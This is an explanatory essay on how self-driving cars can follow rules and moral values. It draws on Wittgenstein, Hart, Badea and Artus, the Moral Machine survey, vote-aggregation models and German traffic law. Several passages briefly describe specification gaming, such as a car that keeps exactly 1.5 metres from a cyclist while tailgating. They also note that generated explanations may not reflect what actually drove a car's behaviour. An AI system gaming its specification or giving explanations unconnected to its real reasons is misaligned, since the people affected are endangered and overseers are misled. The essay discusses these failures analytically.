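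Wittgenstein thought the paradox came from the mistaken assumption that people must interpret a rule before they can follow it. If they had to, each interpretation would need another, and nobody could begin. He concluded that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and that it shows in what people do from one case to the next. Following a rule is a practice, and people learn it through training, much as they learn to obey orders. A person asked to justify how he follows a rule soon runs out of reasons and can only reply that this is what he does.

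Badea and Artus agree with Wittgenstein that a rule cannot contain the criteria for its own application, but they also hold that people must always interpret rules, an assumption he rejected. Human drivers are in the same position as cars if Badea and Artus are right. If Wittgenstein is right, practice settles what most rules mean for people, and the remaining question is whether a machine can take part in that practice.

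### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a more moderate conclusion. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or aeroplanes. General terms have clear cases and others that their meaning does not settle, a feature Hart called open texture. He argued that rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they use general terms that also need interpreting.

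Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid the problem by writing more detailed rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. His example is a child's electric toy car. The lawmakers chose peace and quiet over motor traffic, but they never weighed peace and quiet against the pleasure of children with toy cars, so studying the word "vehicle" more closely can't show whether they wanted to ban them.

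This is a serious objection to formal specification. A regulator could define a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, which would settle whether the toy car counts but would also ban motorised wheelchairs. Hart warned that lawmakers who fix a term's meaning in this way gain predictability by settling future cases "in the dark". He proposed leaving some questions open until a court or an official could look at the actual case. A self-driving car cannot wait for a court, because its software has to decide within a fraction of a second how to treat a new kind of vehicle that appears in front of it.

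Hart's main example of a standard that is hard to reduce to exact rules is due care in traffic. Due care usually includes stopping, looking and listening, and a driver sacrifices almost nothing by doing so, "unless of course a man bleeding to death is being driven to the hospital". The law is meant to require precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much else, and Hart thought people could not say how much was too much before they saw the particular case.

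Still, Hart was defending rules. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008), he devised the example to answer the legal realists, who he thought had concentrated on difficult appeals and overlooked how easily most rules apply. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is a good example of one that applies easily. Either side would do, but everyone needs to be able to tell which one the country has picked, and few circumstances justify an exception. Hart also thought that a rule with unlisted exceptions, one that ends with "unless", still binds people in ordinary cases. On his account, exact rules could therefore cover much of everyday driving.

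Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, denied that words settle even the clear cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether Hart's ban would keep out a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who settled down with a blanket and pillow but hadn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but the law seems aimed at the other man.

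A similar case could easily arise on the road. A worker carries a stop sign across the pavement to his van. A self-driving car's camera correctly detects the stop sign, and the car has a rule to stop at stop signs. A human driver knows without thinking that this sign doesn't apply to traffic. A programmer could restrict the rule to signs on posts, but then the car would ignore a crossing guard who holds up a stop sign outside a school.

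### Errors of aim and errors of fact

The car that stops for the worker has not misperceived anything, so Badea and Artus would class its error as a mistake of intention. They divide such mistakes into those about goals and those about limits, which are things the machine should not do on the way to its goal. A car makes the first kind when a passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible and it takes a short cut at full speed along a street where children are leaving school. The car that follows half a metre behind a cyclist makes the second kind. Badea and Artus also count specification gaming here, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions without producing the result people wanted.

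The car would make an instrumental mistake if it took a pedestrian in a dark coat for a shadow, or expected a cyclist to stop when she was about to ride on.

Badea and Artus want to keep the two kinds of error apart by separating the software that handles moral reasoning from the software that handles facts. Developers could then supply the facts themselves and examine the moral reasoning alone. They could do this in a driving simulator that gives the planner the true position and future path of everyone on the road. Any bad decision the planner still made would be a mistake of intention.

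On a real road, errors of perception are hard to separate from errors in deciding when to brake. If a car is unsure whether a shape is a pedestrian, does not brake, and hits a child, the fault may lie in the threshold for braking even though the accident looks like a failure to see. This is the case if the car's estimate was as good as the sensors allowed.

### Why a car raises the stakes

Badea and Artus propose a law of interpretative exposure, under which the interpretation problem becomes more dangerous as a machine gains causal power, meaning how much of the world it can affect and how serious the effects can be. A self-driving car that misreads "quickest route" can kill someone, while a navigation app that makes the same mistake wastes ten minutes of someone's time.

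They offer no unit for causal power, and they admit that calling the relation a law is self-indulgent. Kinetic energy gives a rough idea of how the relation might apply to a car. A two-tonne car carries about 193 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 48 at 25 km/h, so halving its speed removes three-quarters of the energy it could bring to a crash. The number of cars also matters, because a human driver who misunderstands a rule affects one car, while a software update can put the same misunderstanding into a whole fleet overnight.

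The practical advice is to give a machine no more causal power than its reasoning can handle. Badea and Artus mention a view that the most powerful system it is safe to start with is a moral adviser, which recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. A cautious developer of cars might begin with software that advises a human driver, move on to a slow shuttle on a fixed route, and only later allow higher speeds. An operational design domain already limits a car in this way. The law implies that developers should set its boundaries by how well the car applies rules in unfamiliar situations, as well as by how well it detects its surroundings.

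Driving slowly can hold up other traffic, as it did when Google's 25 mph limit left a queue behind one of its cars. Low speed also does not always reduce the danger, because a stationary car can block a fire engine.

### Values ranked above goals

Badea and Artus accept that no remedy will remove the interpretation problem and aim to minimise its effects. They observe that a machine's practical goals are nearly always explicit, while its moral goals almost never are. A car's software specifies a destination, but perhaps nothing that corresponds to consideration for the people the car passes. They would add such values explicitly and rank them above the practical goals, so that a car on its way to the airport would slow down for schoolchildren even if that made it late.

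The ranking resembles the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, which can also place safety above speed. But a rulebook needs an exact measure of how far the car has broken each rule, whereas Badea and Artus want values to stay broad. A car can show consideration for a cyclist, for example, by hanging back, changing lanes or waiting until the road widens. Badea and Artus see this breadth as an advantage because it lets the machine improvise in situations nobody planned for.

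To teach these values, they recommend "show, not tell", a method taken from Wittgenstein. Developers would give the machine the goal of acquiring a certain character, without trying to define consideration completely. They would then examine its behavior and the reasons it gives, and adjust it repeatedly. Some values could start from an established definition, such as the legal definition of "property".

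Hart described a weakness of teaching by example. A father takes off his hat as he enters a church and tells his son to watch. The demonstration doesn't show whether the boy must use the same hand, move at the same speed or put his hat under the seat. The boy copies the right part because he has common sense and knows roughly what adults care about in a church. A car that learns from recordings of drivers slowing down outside schools might respond to the children, the road sign or the time of day. All three fit the recordings, but a car that responds to the time of day might not slow down when children arrive for a Saturday fair.

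Verbal definitions have no clear advantage over examples here. Dallas Baptist University's *Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's remark, made in defence of explaining things by example, that "any general definition may be misunderstood too".

Badea and Artus also suggest what they call relational values, which developers can measure by how people respond to the machine. Their main example is "being trusted." The machine does not need its own theory of trustworthiness, because a particular person's opinion of the machine is the measure. With a self-driving car, passengers could rate each journey and cyclists could report how safe they felt as the car passed.

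The two groups might well disagree, since a car that drives briskly can please its passengers and frighten cyclists. Somebody would then have to decide whose trust counts for more, which is the kind of value judgment the measure was meant to supply. Trust can also be misplaced. A passenger who is reading doesn't notice a near miss, so training a car to raise its trust ratings could make the ride smoother without making it safer.

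### Exact code and rare cases

Engineers might naturally reply that computers don't interpret anything. A formal specification that defined every term exactly would solve the interpretation problem if the problem were only uncertainty about what a rule requires.

But Badea and Artus mean something broader, because they include specification gaming. The 1.5-metre rule is exact, and the car that tailgates the cyclist calculates the distance correctly. Formal specification can end disagreement about what a rule requires even when the rule requires the wrong thing. This answers the engineers, but it also means that much of the problem is the ordinary difficulty of writing a good specification. Engineers can make progress on that through testing, even if they can never prove that they have finished.

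The claim about infinitely many readings is weaker than it sounds. Kripke himself called his sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", and most deviant readings of a traffic rule are equally wild. A car that would misapply a rule only on a road made of glass endangers no one. The danger depends on how often cars act on a bad reading and how much harm follows. The law of interpretative exposure concerns the harm. Badea and Artus do not estimate the frequency, and their argument could not provide an estimate, because it would be equally valid however rarely cars acted on a bad reading.

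However, rarity is less reassuring for a fleet than for a single driver. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once a century. Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 270 times in the distance they had covered by June 2026. Nobody can tell from the philosophy alone how many such situations would lead a car to misapply a rule. The number should be smaller for a shuttle on a fixed route, which encounters less variety than a car that goes anywhere.

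### Values, training and shared practice

Values are open to interpretation too. A car with the value "be considerate" might stop to let a pedestrian cross and so lead him into the path of a car in the next lane. Badea and Artus concede that anything people convey in language or code can be misunderstood, and that programmers have to begin with code. They reply that ranking the values by priority and using people's reactions make the meaning more precise.

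That may be enough to make values useful, but it does not show that a car guided by values would make fewer mistakes than one with a good rulebook. A car guided by values would also be harder to check. Mobileye's proof that a car will not hit the vehicle ahead depends on the safe gap being a number, and nobody could prove anything comparable about a car whose only instruction was to be considerate. Developers could reasonably use both, with exact rules for things like stopping distance and values to help the car choose among the paths those rules permit.

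If training and practice settle what rules mean for people, as Wittgenstein's answer to the paradox suggests, they might do the same for machines. He described a teacher who demonstrates, lets the pupil copy, and then encourages him or holds him back. Training a car with rewards and penalties looks rather similar.

A learner driver shares a great deal with her instructor before her first lesson, and the lessons add only a little to it. She already knows what it is like to be frightened by a close pass, and that a child may run after a ball. Wittgenstein called shared human behaviour the "system of reference" by which we interpret an unknown language. A neural network trained on the same demonstrations lacks this background, so it may respond as she does in every ordinary case and still diverge from her in an unusual one. Badea and Artus propose that people serve as moral exemplars for machines,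 but they report no test of whether a car would copy the features of an exemplar's driving that matter.

Wittgenstein's account does not in principle rule out a machine that follows rules, though. He thought rule-following lay in what people do, so a car that handled new cases as good drivers do, and accepted correction when it failed to, would meet much of his description. Hart adds that someone following a rule would cite it if challenged. A person who stops at a red light without thinking meets this condition, but a baby who happens to push a chess piece onto the right square does not. Badea and Artus likewise want a machine to justify its choices so that people can judge its character.

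Hart acknowledged that a justification can be a pretence, as when a judge decides on a hunch and picks a rule afterwards. Software that generates explanations could likewise produce a plausible reason that had no influence on the car's behaviour. But developers can test a car, as nobody can test a judge, by replaying the scene outside the school in a simulator, removing the children, the sign or the parked cars one at a time, and seeing when the car stops slowing down.

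## The view that cars should follow public moral judgment

Replaying a scene in a simulator can show which features of the scene a car responds to, but someone still has to decide which features it should respond to. Badea and Artus leave much of that decision to developers, Sütfeld and colleagues want regulators to make it, and other researchers would ask the public.

### Why ask the public

The democratic argument starts from the claim that no one is better placed than the public to decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries, so engineers have no agreed set of correct principles to program. Manufacturers, as Goodall warned, have a motive to favour their own passengers. Everyone who rides in these cars or shares a road with them bears some of the risk, and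 on this view that entitles them to a say in how the cars distribute it. Noothigattu and colleagues would settle for what society agrees on when nobody can establish the right answer.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) also argue, in *The Moral Machine experiment*, that even if ethicists agreed on how a car should behave in a crash dilemma, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the answer so much that they refused to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. If self-driving cars prevent as many injuries as Waymo's figures suggest, that refusal would lead to more deaths.

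Requiring that the public accept the rules for self-driving cars is a weaker demand than giving the public a say in them. People might accept a rule they would never have chosen, and a manufacturer could win acceptance through advertising. If people are entitled to a say because they bear the risk, then a pedestrian who will never own a self-driving car has as strong a claim as the customer who buys one.

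### Forty million decisions

Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge crash dilemmas, to find out what the public thinks. It opened in June 2016, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions in ten languages.

Each dilemma showed a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone, and the user chose what it should do by clicking on one of two outcomes. In one dilemma, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside.

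Each session had 13 dilemmas. The software generated one entirely at random. The other 12 tested the potential victims' age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species (human or pet), with two dilemmas for each attribute. In every dilemma the software also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

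The researchers varied everything at once, which let them separate the effects of the attributes statistically. For each attribute, they calculated how much more likely users were to spare characters who had it than characters who had its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scene. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives the figures for all nine attributes.

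| Users tended to spare | Rather than | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More people | Fewer people | 0.51 |
| Younger people | Older people | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally | Jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status | People of lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fitter people | Less fit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
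| Those who die if the car swerves | Those who die if it stays on course | 0.06 |

In a direct choice between a younger and an older group, a difference of 0.49 means that users spared the younger one about 75% of the time and the older one about 25%. This does not mean that they valued a young life three times as much. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against the same inference in kidney allocation, where a 90% preference for young patients would not make a young patient nine times as valuable. Nearly everyone might favour the young, but only by a small margin. Goodall's formula for the bus on the bridge requires a measure of how much worse one outcome is than another, which these percentages do not provide.

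Awad and colleagues suggest using the three strongest preferences as building blocks for discussing machine ethics, whether or not policymakers endorse them. They compare these preferences with the guidelines that a German ethics commission issued in 2017, which were then the only official ones of their kind. The commission agreed that cars should put human life before animal life. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. It ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, and so rejected the preference for sparing younger people, which three-quarters of the choices on the website supported.

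Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no special status must be ready to explain why, and must expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They do not conclude that the commission was wrong. Even someone who thinks the public is mistaken can use the survey to prepare that explanation and anticipate the backlash.

### Three clusters of countries

A single worldwide average would be a poor guide if countries disagreed. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, scored each on the nine preferences and used an algorithm to group countries with similar scores. Three clusters emerged:

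- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** many countries in the Far East, such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories that France influenced.

The clusters differ mainly in how strong their respondents' preferences are. Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger preference for both. Southern respondents also strongly preferred sparing women and the fit, and had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people crossing legally were about the same in all three clusters.

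Differences in strength can still change what a car does. If one country gives the number of victims slightly more weight than their age, and its neighbour does the reverse, the same crash would have different victims on each side of the border. France belongs to the Southern cluster and Spain to the Western one, so a car that followed local opinion would have to change its values when it crossed from one to the other. Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would need a separate version for each country, and complains that advocates of public judgment have not answered.

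Some of the national differences also have uncomfortable explanations. Respondents from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status. Those from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, presumably because they were used to people breaking the rules. Awad and colleagues did not try to establish causes, but if living with inequality leads people to value the rich more, a car that followed local opinion would add to that inequality.

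### Who answered

People found the website on their own, often through social media, and chose to take part. Of roughly 586,000 users who gave their details, 27% were women. Most users were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Hölzer notes that too few people in African countries took part for an African cluster to appear.

The sample is so large that the averages are extremely precise, with a standard error of 0.0008 for the age preference. But these averages describe only the people who visited the site, and forty million more responses from similar visitors would not show what anyone else thinks.

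Awad and colleagues tested whether the excess of young men in their sample mattered by reweighting their American respondents to match the national population in age, gender, income and education. The order and direction of the preferences stayed the same, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. No preference reversed between men and women, old and young, rich and poor, conservative and progressive, or religious and non-religious respondents. This is good evidence that the main results do not depend on the excess of young men. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who seek out a game about fatal crashes and people who don't.

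The researchers say their sample arguably resembles the internet-connected people who will be early customers for self-driving cars. This helps the argument from acceptance more than the argument from risk, because people unlike them, such as an 80-year-old who walks to the shops and has never heard of the Moral Machine, also bear some of the risk.

The dilemmas also left out uncertainty. Users knew for sure who was a child and who would die, which a real car can never determine with certainty. Researchers disagree about whether crash dilemmas are a fair test of a car. Finally, Awad and colleagues recorded people's opinions before many such cars were on the road, and expected that these opinions might change once cars had killed identifiable people.

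### Turning answers into a decision

A car cannot consult 2.3 million people in the middle of a crash. Noothigattu and colleagues, who include three of the Moral Machine's creators, designed a system that works out in advance how people would vote. It has four steps:

1. **Collect.** People compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users.
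2. **Learn.** For each voter, software learns a model that can predict the voter's preference between any two outcomes, including ones the voter never saw.
3. **Summarise.** The software averages the individual models into one.
4. **Decide.** In a new dilemma, the average model scores the available options, and the car takes the one with the best score.

In the version they built, a voter's model is a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their age. An outcome's score, μ, is the weighted sum of its features. People do not always choose consistently, so the model adds random variation to each score and predicts that the voter will prefer outcome a to outcome b with probability

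P(a preferred to b) = Φ(μ(a) − μ(b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 84%. Learning a voter's model means finding the weights that best explain the voter's choices.

Suppose a car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill two people crossing on a red light. If it swerves, it will kill one person crossing legally. Three voters, A, B and C, have taken the survey. The weights in the table are invented and measure how bad an outcome is, so the option with the lowest total wins.

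| Voter | Weight per death | Extra weight if the victim crossed legally | Total for staying on course | Total for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Swerve |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Swerve |
| C | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | Stay |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | Stay |

The car stays on course and kills two people, although two of the three voters would have wanted it to swerve. C's strong preference outweighs the mild preferences of A and B.

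Noothigattu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to rule this out. Voting rules often pick different winners, but by this theorem the option with the best score always wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most common voting rules meet these conditions. However, the theorem applies to the votes that the average model predicts, which can differ from those the real voters would cast. In the example, the average model predicts that 58% of the public would stay on course, but 67% of the actual voters would swerve.

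One could defend this as an advantage, since it may be fairer to give one person more influence when they care a great deal about which option the car takes and the other two hardly mind. But the model infers how much voters care from how consistent their choices are, because nobody asked them directly. Someone who spares the law-abiding every time gets a heavy weight for legality, while someone who hesitates over each case and decides some of them differently gets lighter weights on everything. C's consistency may not reflect strong feeling, because C may have picked a rule just to get through the session quickly.

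The model also has little data on each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest asking each voter to make a few dozen comparisons, but the Moral Machine data contain 14 per voter on average. From these, the model has to infer how the voter would judge millions of other dilemmas. Hart's worry about the toy car in the park also applies, because a voter who has never considered a certain combination of facts may have no view about it for the model to learn. Pooling data from over a million voters reduces random error, but it does not supply the missing views.

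### Screening public opinion

In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) argue for using the same data more cautiously. They argue that preferences like those in the Moral Machine cannot directly inform policy, but that policymakers should not disregard them.

Savulescu and colleagues adapt the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with general moral principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit together. They apply this method to a whole society. Researchers first collect public preferences and "launder" them, removing the effects of bias and badly designed questions. They then compare the remaining preferences with moral theories, mainly those that philosophers still take seriously after decades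 of criticism. A policy has stronger support when it matches public preferences more closely and when it fits more of these theories.

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, apply the method to crash dilemmas. According to Hölzer's review, they deny both that morality is to be found in the "ivory tower" and that it is whatever most people believe. They add human rights as a third element to settle cases that opinion and theory leave unclear.

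The example of age shows how the steps work together. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for saving the young, but most people in a smaller survey chose to treat all ages equally when given that option, so public opinion is divided. Moral theories are divided too, since a follower of Kant's duty-based ethics would forbid any distinction by personal features, while a utilitarian would favour the young, who on average have more life ahead of them. Paulo and Kirchmair then use human rights to decide that the car should ignore age, because those rights include a right to equality and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination.

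They also recommend that cars ignore gender and social status, reduce overall risk, put humans first, save the greater number, respect traffic rules and interfere as little as possible with the course of events. The screen keeps two of the three preferences that Awad and colleagues found strongest and removes the preference for sparing the young.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote his review as a doctoral student, finds the approach promising but incomplete. He objects that Paulo and Kirchmair do not say how much public support is needed to make up for a given amount of theoretical doubt. In Rawls's version, principles and judgments are used to correct each other, whereas in theirs policymakers seem only to add them up. He also doubts that human rights contribute anything independent, since in the case of age they lead to the same conclusion as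 Kantian ethics. Human rights may also rule out some policies without settling which of the rest to adopt.

His doubt about independence is the most damaging of these for the worked example. If the right to equality expresses the same moral idea as the Kantian ban, the method counts that idea twice and the utilitarian view once. Paulo and Kirchmair could reply that human rights carry extra authority because states agreed on them over a long period, which they have not done for any moral theory. That would be a political reason to treat people of all ages equally, and probably a good one for a regulator, but it does not resolve the moral disagreement.

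The method also gives power back to the experts, who must decide which answers are biased and which theories are serious. Those decisions can settle the outcome before anyone looks at the survey. This weakens the democratic case, which started from the fact that experts disagree. But the screening is public, so people can challenge it, whereas a company could adjust its cost function without telling anyone.

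This has limited practical relevance today because, as Hölzer points out, current cars cannot reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in a group. A ban on using age would therefore have little effect yet, and cars could follow a duty to save the greater number only some of the time. Hölzer wants policymakers to rely on surveys whose scenarios reflect what a car can perceive.

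Savulescu has since extended the method to other fields. *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, which he wrote with Tsiakiri and Yeo, compares it with referendums on whether healthcare should take account of patients' responsibility for their own health. They find that referendums often give coarse results that miss people's reasons. He also co-leads a national research programme in Singapore that is named after the method and covers artificial intelligence as well as medicine, according to a job notice that Bauer (2026) posted on *The Experimental Philosophy Blog*.

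### What a majority cannot settle

Hubert Etienne rejects using the Moral Machine to guide cars. Rigley (2022) summarises his argument in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* and finds most compelling the distinction between describing what people believe is right and establishing what is right. A survey can show that most people would spare the younger pedestrian, but they could all be mistaken. Etienne adds that users gave their first reaction instead of reasoning about the question, and that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

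Noothigattu and colleagues offer an approximation for use where people cannot agree on the moral truth, and do not claim to have found that truth. They cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may improve on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. Mistakes cancel out only when people err in different directions, so averaging preserves a prejudice that most people share. Moral Machine users favoured people of high social status as strongly as they favoured people who were obeying the law, and nothing in the average shows that the preference for high status is much harder to defend.

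Etienne also objects that people reason and argue about such questions rather than settling them by vote, and that they are entitled to their own opinions. This is a strong objection to a system that turns quick clicks into a decision, but a weaker one to other forms of public involvement. A citizens' panel, for example, could hear from engineers and injured pedestrians and debate for several days before voting. Awad and colleagues themselves hoped their experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

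Even an informed majority can wrong a minority. Users of the Moral Machine spared executives more often than homeless people, and dogs more often than criminals. In ordinary politics, a group that loses one vote may win the next, but a homeless pedestrian would lose to an executive in every otherwise equal dilemma, in every car that used the same averaged judgments, until someone updated the software.

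Defenders can point out that the groups disadvantaged by a preference often share it. Older respondents also favoured the young, and lower-income respondents also favoured people of high status, so the results do not simply show groups voting for their own interests. But few homeless people are likely to have played the game, and an elderly man who would die to save a child has no authority to make that choice for his neighbour.

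Paulo and Kirchmair's use of human rights is a better answer, because rights exist partly to protect people from majorities. Savulescu and colleagues likewise warn that widely held views may be harmful. But this protection depends on which rights are recognized. Although most jurisdictions ban age discrimination, some do not, and in those the tie between opinion and theory would remain.

Etienne also argues that a machine is not a moral agent and that the chain of responsibility breaks when it makes moral decisions. A voting system makes this worse, since nobody could hold 1.3 million anonymous users responsible for a death. A legislature that studied the survey and then passed a law would be accountable for the result. Etienne would rather leave moral decisions to human drivers, but a robotaxi has no driver, and its software will do something in a crash even if no one has considered the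 ethics.

Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, said the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy. On this account, respondents' preference for sparing executives over homeless people is a warning against programming cars to follow public opinion. The original article partly supports him, since it tells policymakers not to treat the data as the final word and says that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, by the same team, acknowledges that such surveys raise numerous concerns and reports that the public and experts have different preferences.

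This is a fair defence of the survey, but it does not cover the voting system, which three of Bonnefon's co-authors helped to build from the same data. Noothigattu and colleagues write that the website was originally meant to help researchers understand people's decisions, and that their work began when they realised it could also be used to automate those decisions. Under their proposal, a car would follow the votes only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not resolve it, so how often public judgment decided the outcome would depend on how much the law already covers.

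## The view that traffic law already supplies the values

Some engineers think the law already covers nearly every choice a self-driving car has to make. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* that developers only have to translate existing legal principles into engineering requirements, "with no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

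Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford University, wrote the paper with a group at Ford. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Ford has a policy of always following the law, and the project began with the question of whether that policy applies to automated driving.

### Driving as a social contract

Road users put each other at some risk and accept some risk in return. D'Amato and colleagues treat traffic law as the social contract that governs this exchange. Road users owe one another a duty of care, and legislators and judges have adjusted the terms over time to balance safety against mobility. On this view, a car that keeps to the contract has met its ethical as well as its legal obligations, and has no further duty to bring about the best result for society.

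The contract includes much more than the traffic code. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that American states adapt, tells drivers to stay "as nearly as practicable" within a single lane, and a programmer might reasonably ask what "practicable" means. The highest criminal court in Texas answered part of that question in *Leming v. Texas* (2016), when it held that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from his bike lane.

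Courts also excuse some clear breaches under the necessity defence. In a 1987 Californian appeal similar to Hart's example of a driver rushing a bleeding man to hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the defendant must have reasonably believed that there was an emergency, and must not have intentionally caused it. The threatened harm must have been imminent, with no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law, and it must outweigh the harm the defendant did.

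D'Amato and colleagues condense all this into four principles:

- **Principle 0:** The car keeps its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1:** The car may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. This applies only if no lawful path would avoid the collision, obeying the rule would do more harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
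- **Principle 2A:** In all other cases, the car obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule calls for judgment, the car may choose a manoeuvre that helps traffic move, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

### A cyclist enters the lane

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h on a two-lane road when a cyclist who was standing at the roadside wobbles into its lane 25 metres ahead. The car responds in 0.3 seconds and can brake at 8 m/s². The numbers are invented, but Stanford HAI uses the same dilemma to introduce Gerdes's work.

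The planner first searches for a lawful path that avoids the cyclist. The car needs 31 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it hits the cyclist at about 35 km/h. It has no room to pass inside the lane. A collision is therefore imminent and no lawful path avoids it, which satisfies the first conditions of Principle 1.

The planner then evaluates crossing the centre line. If the car can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², it moves two metres to the left in about 24 metres of travel, just before it reaches the cyclist. Whether the car may cross the line depends on the other lane.

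| Opposite lane | What the car does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clear for a long way | Crosses the line and returns | It breaks a rule but endangers nobody |
| A motorcyclist is close | Stays in its lane and brakes | Swerving would breach its duty to her |
| Hidden by a bend | Stays in its lane and brakes | It cannot tell what harm it would do |

In the last two cases the car hits the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues would say it has still kept its side of the contract, because the cyclist entered space that others were supposed to leave free for the car. The motorcyclist was in no danger unless the car put her in it, and she had done nothing to lose her protection.

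To program this, developers need to know how close the car may come to someone before it breaches its duty. D'Amato and colleagues propose a "duty of care envelope" around the car, a minimum distance that depends on speed, road surface and the kind of road user nearby. This distance is smaller than the safe gap in Mobileye's model, which guarantees that the car can stop. They warn that too large an envelope could rule out a feasible escape, because the planner would treat the opposite lane as blocked by a vehicle that was still far enough away for the car to cross and return.

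Under these principles, the car does not have to compare injuries, which was the morally difficult part of Goodall's formula. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however mild or severe. This makes the calculation easy, but it can forbid the less harmful option. Suppose the oncoming vehicle is a heavy lorry and the car could avoid the cyclist by swerving just far enough to scrape along the lorry's side. The lorry driver would probably be unhurt, but Principle 0 forbids the swerve because the car would breach its duty to that driver.

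It would also forbid the car from swerving towards one person to save five. D'Amato and colleagues support this by citing a paper by Judith Jarvis Thomson, the philosopher who named the trolley problem, for the view that rights take priority over the general good. But as Hölzer explains, Thomson argued in the same paper that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. She gave up that position in 2008, so her later view supports the principles better than the paper D'Amato and colleagues cite.

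### German law on dilemmas

Germany had begun to write rules for such cases in the 2017 guidelines of its Ethics Commission. The commission prohibited both distinguishing between people by personal features and offsetting one victim against another. It added that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not, which is close to Principle 0. But it said that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, and it did not fully explain how this fits with the ban on offsetting victims.

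The commission thought a true dilemma between one life and another could not be standardised in advance. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may find him not to blame. The court makes that judgment afterwards, about one person in one situation, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn it into a general instruction for software.

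The German Act on Autonomous Driving of 2021 made part of this binding. As Hölzer explains, Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires level 4 self-driving cars to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, with human life first. If the choice is between human lives, it must not weight them by personal characteristics.

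The second requirement settles the choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a parked car, and the third rules out the preference for the young that the Moral Machine recorded. Neither settles whether two lives outweigh one. The third requirement doesn't rule out counting the people at risk, because their number is not a personal characteristic, and a duty to "reduce harm" could easily include reducing the number of deaths. However, the commission's ban on offsetting victims suggests that two lives should not outweigh one.

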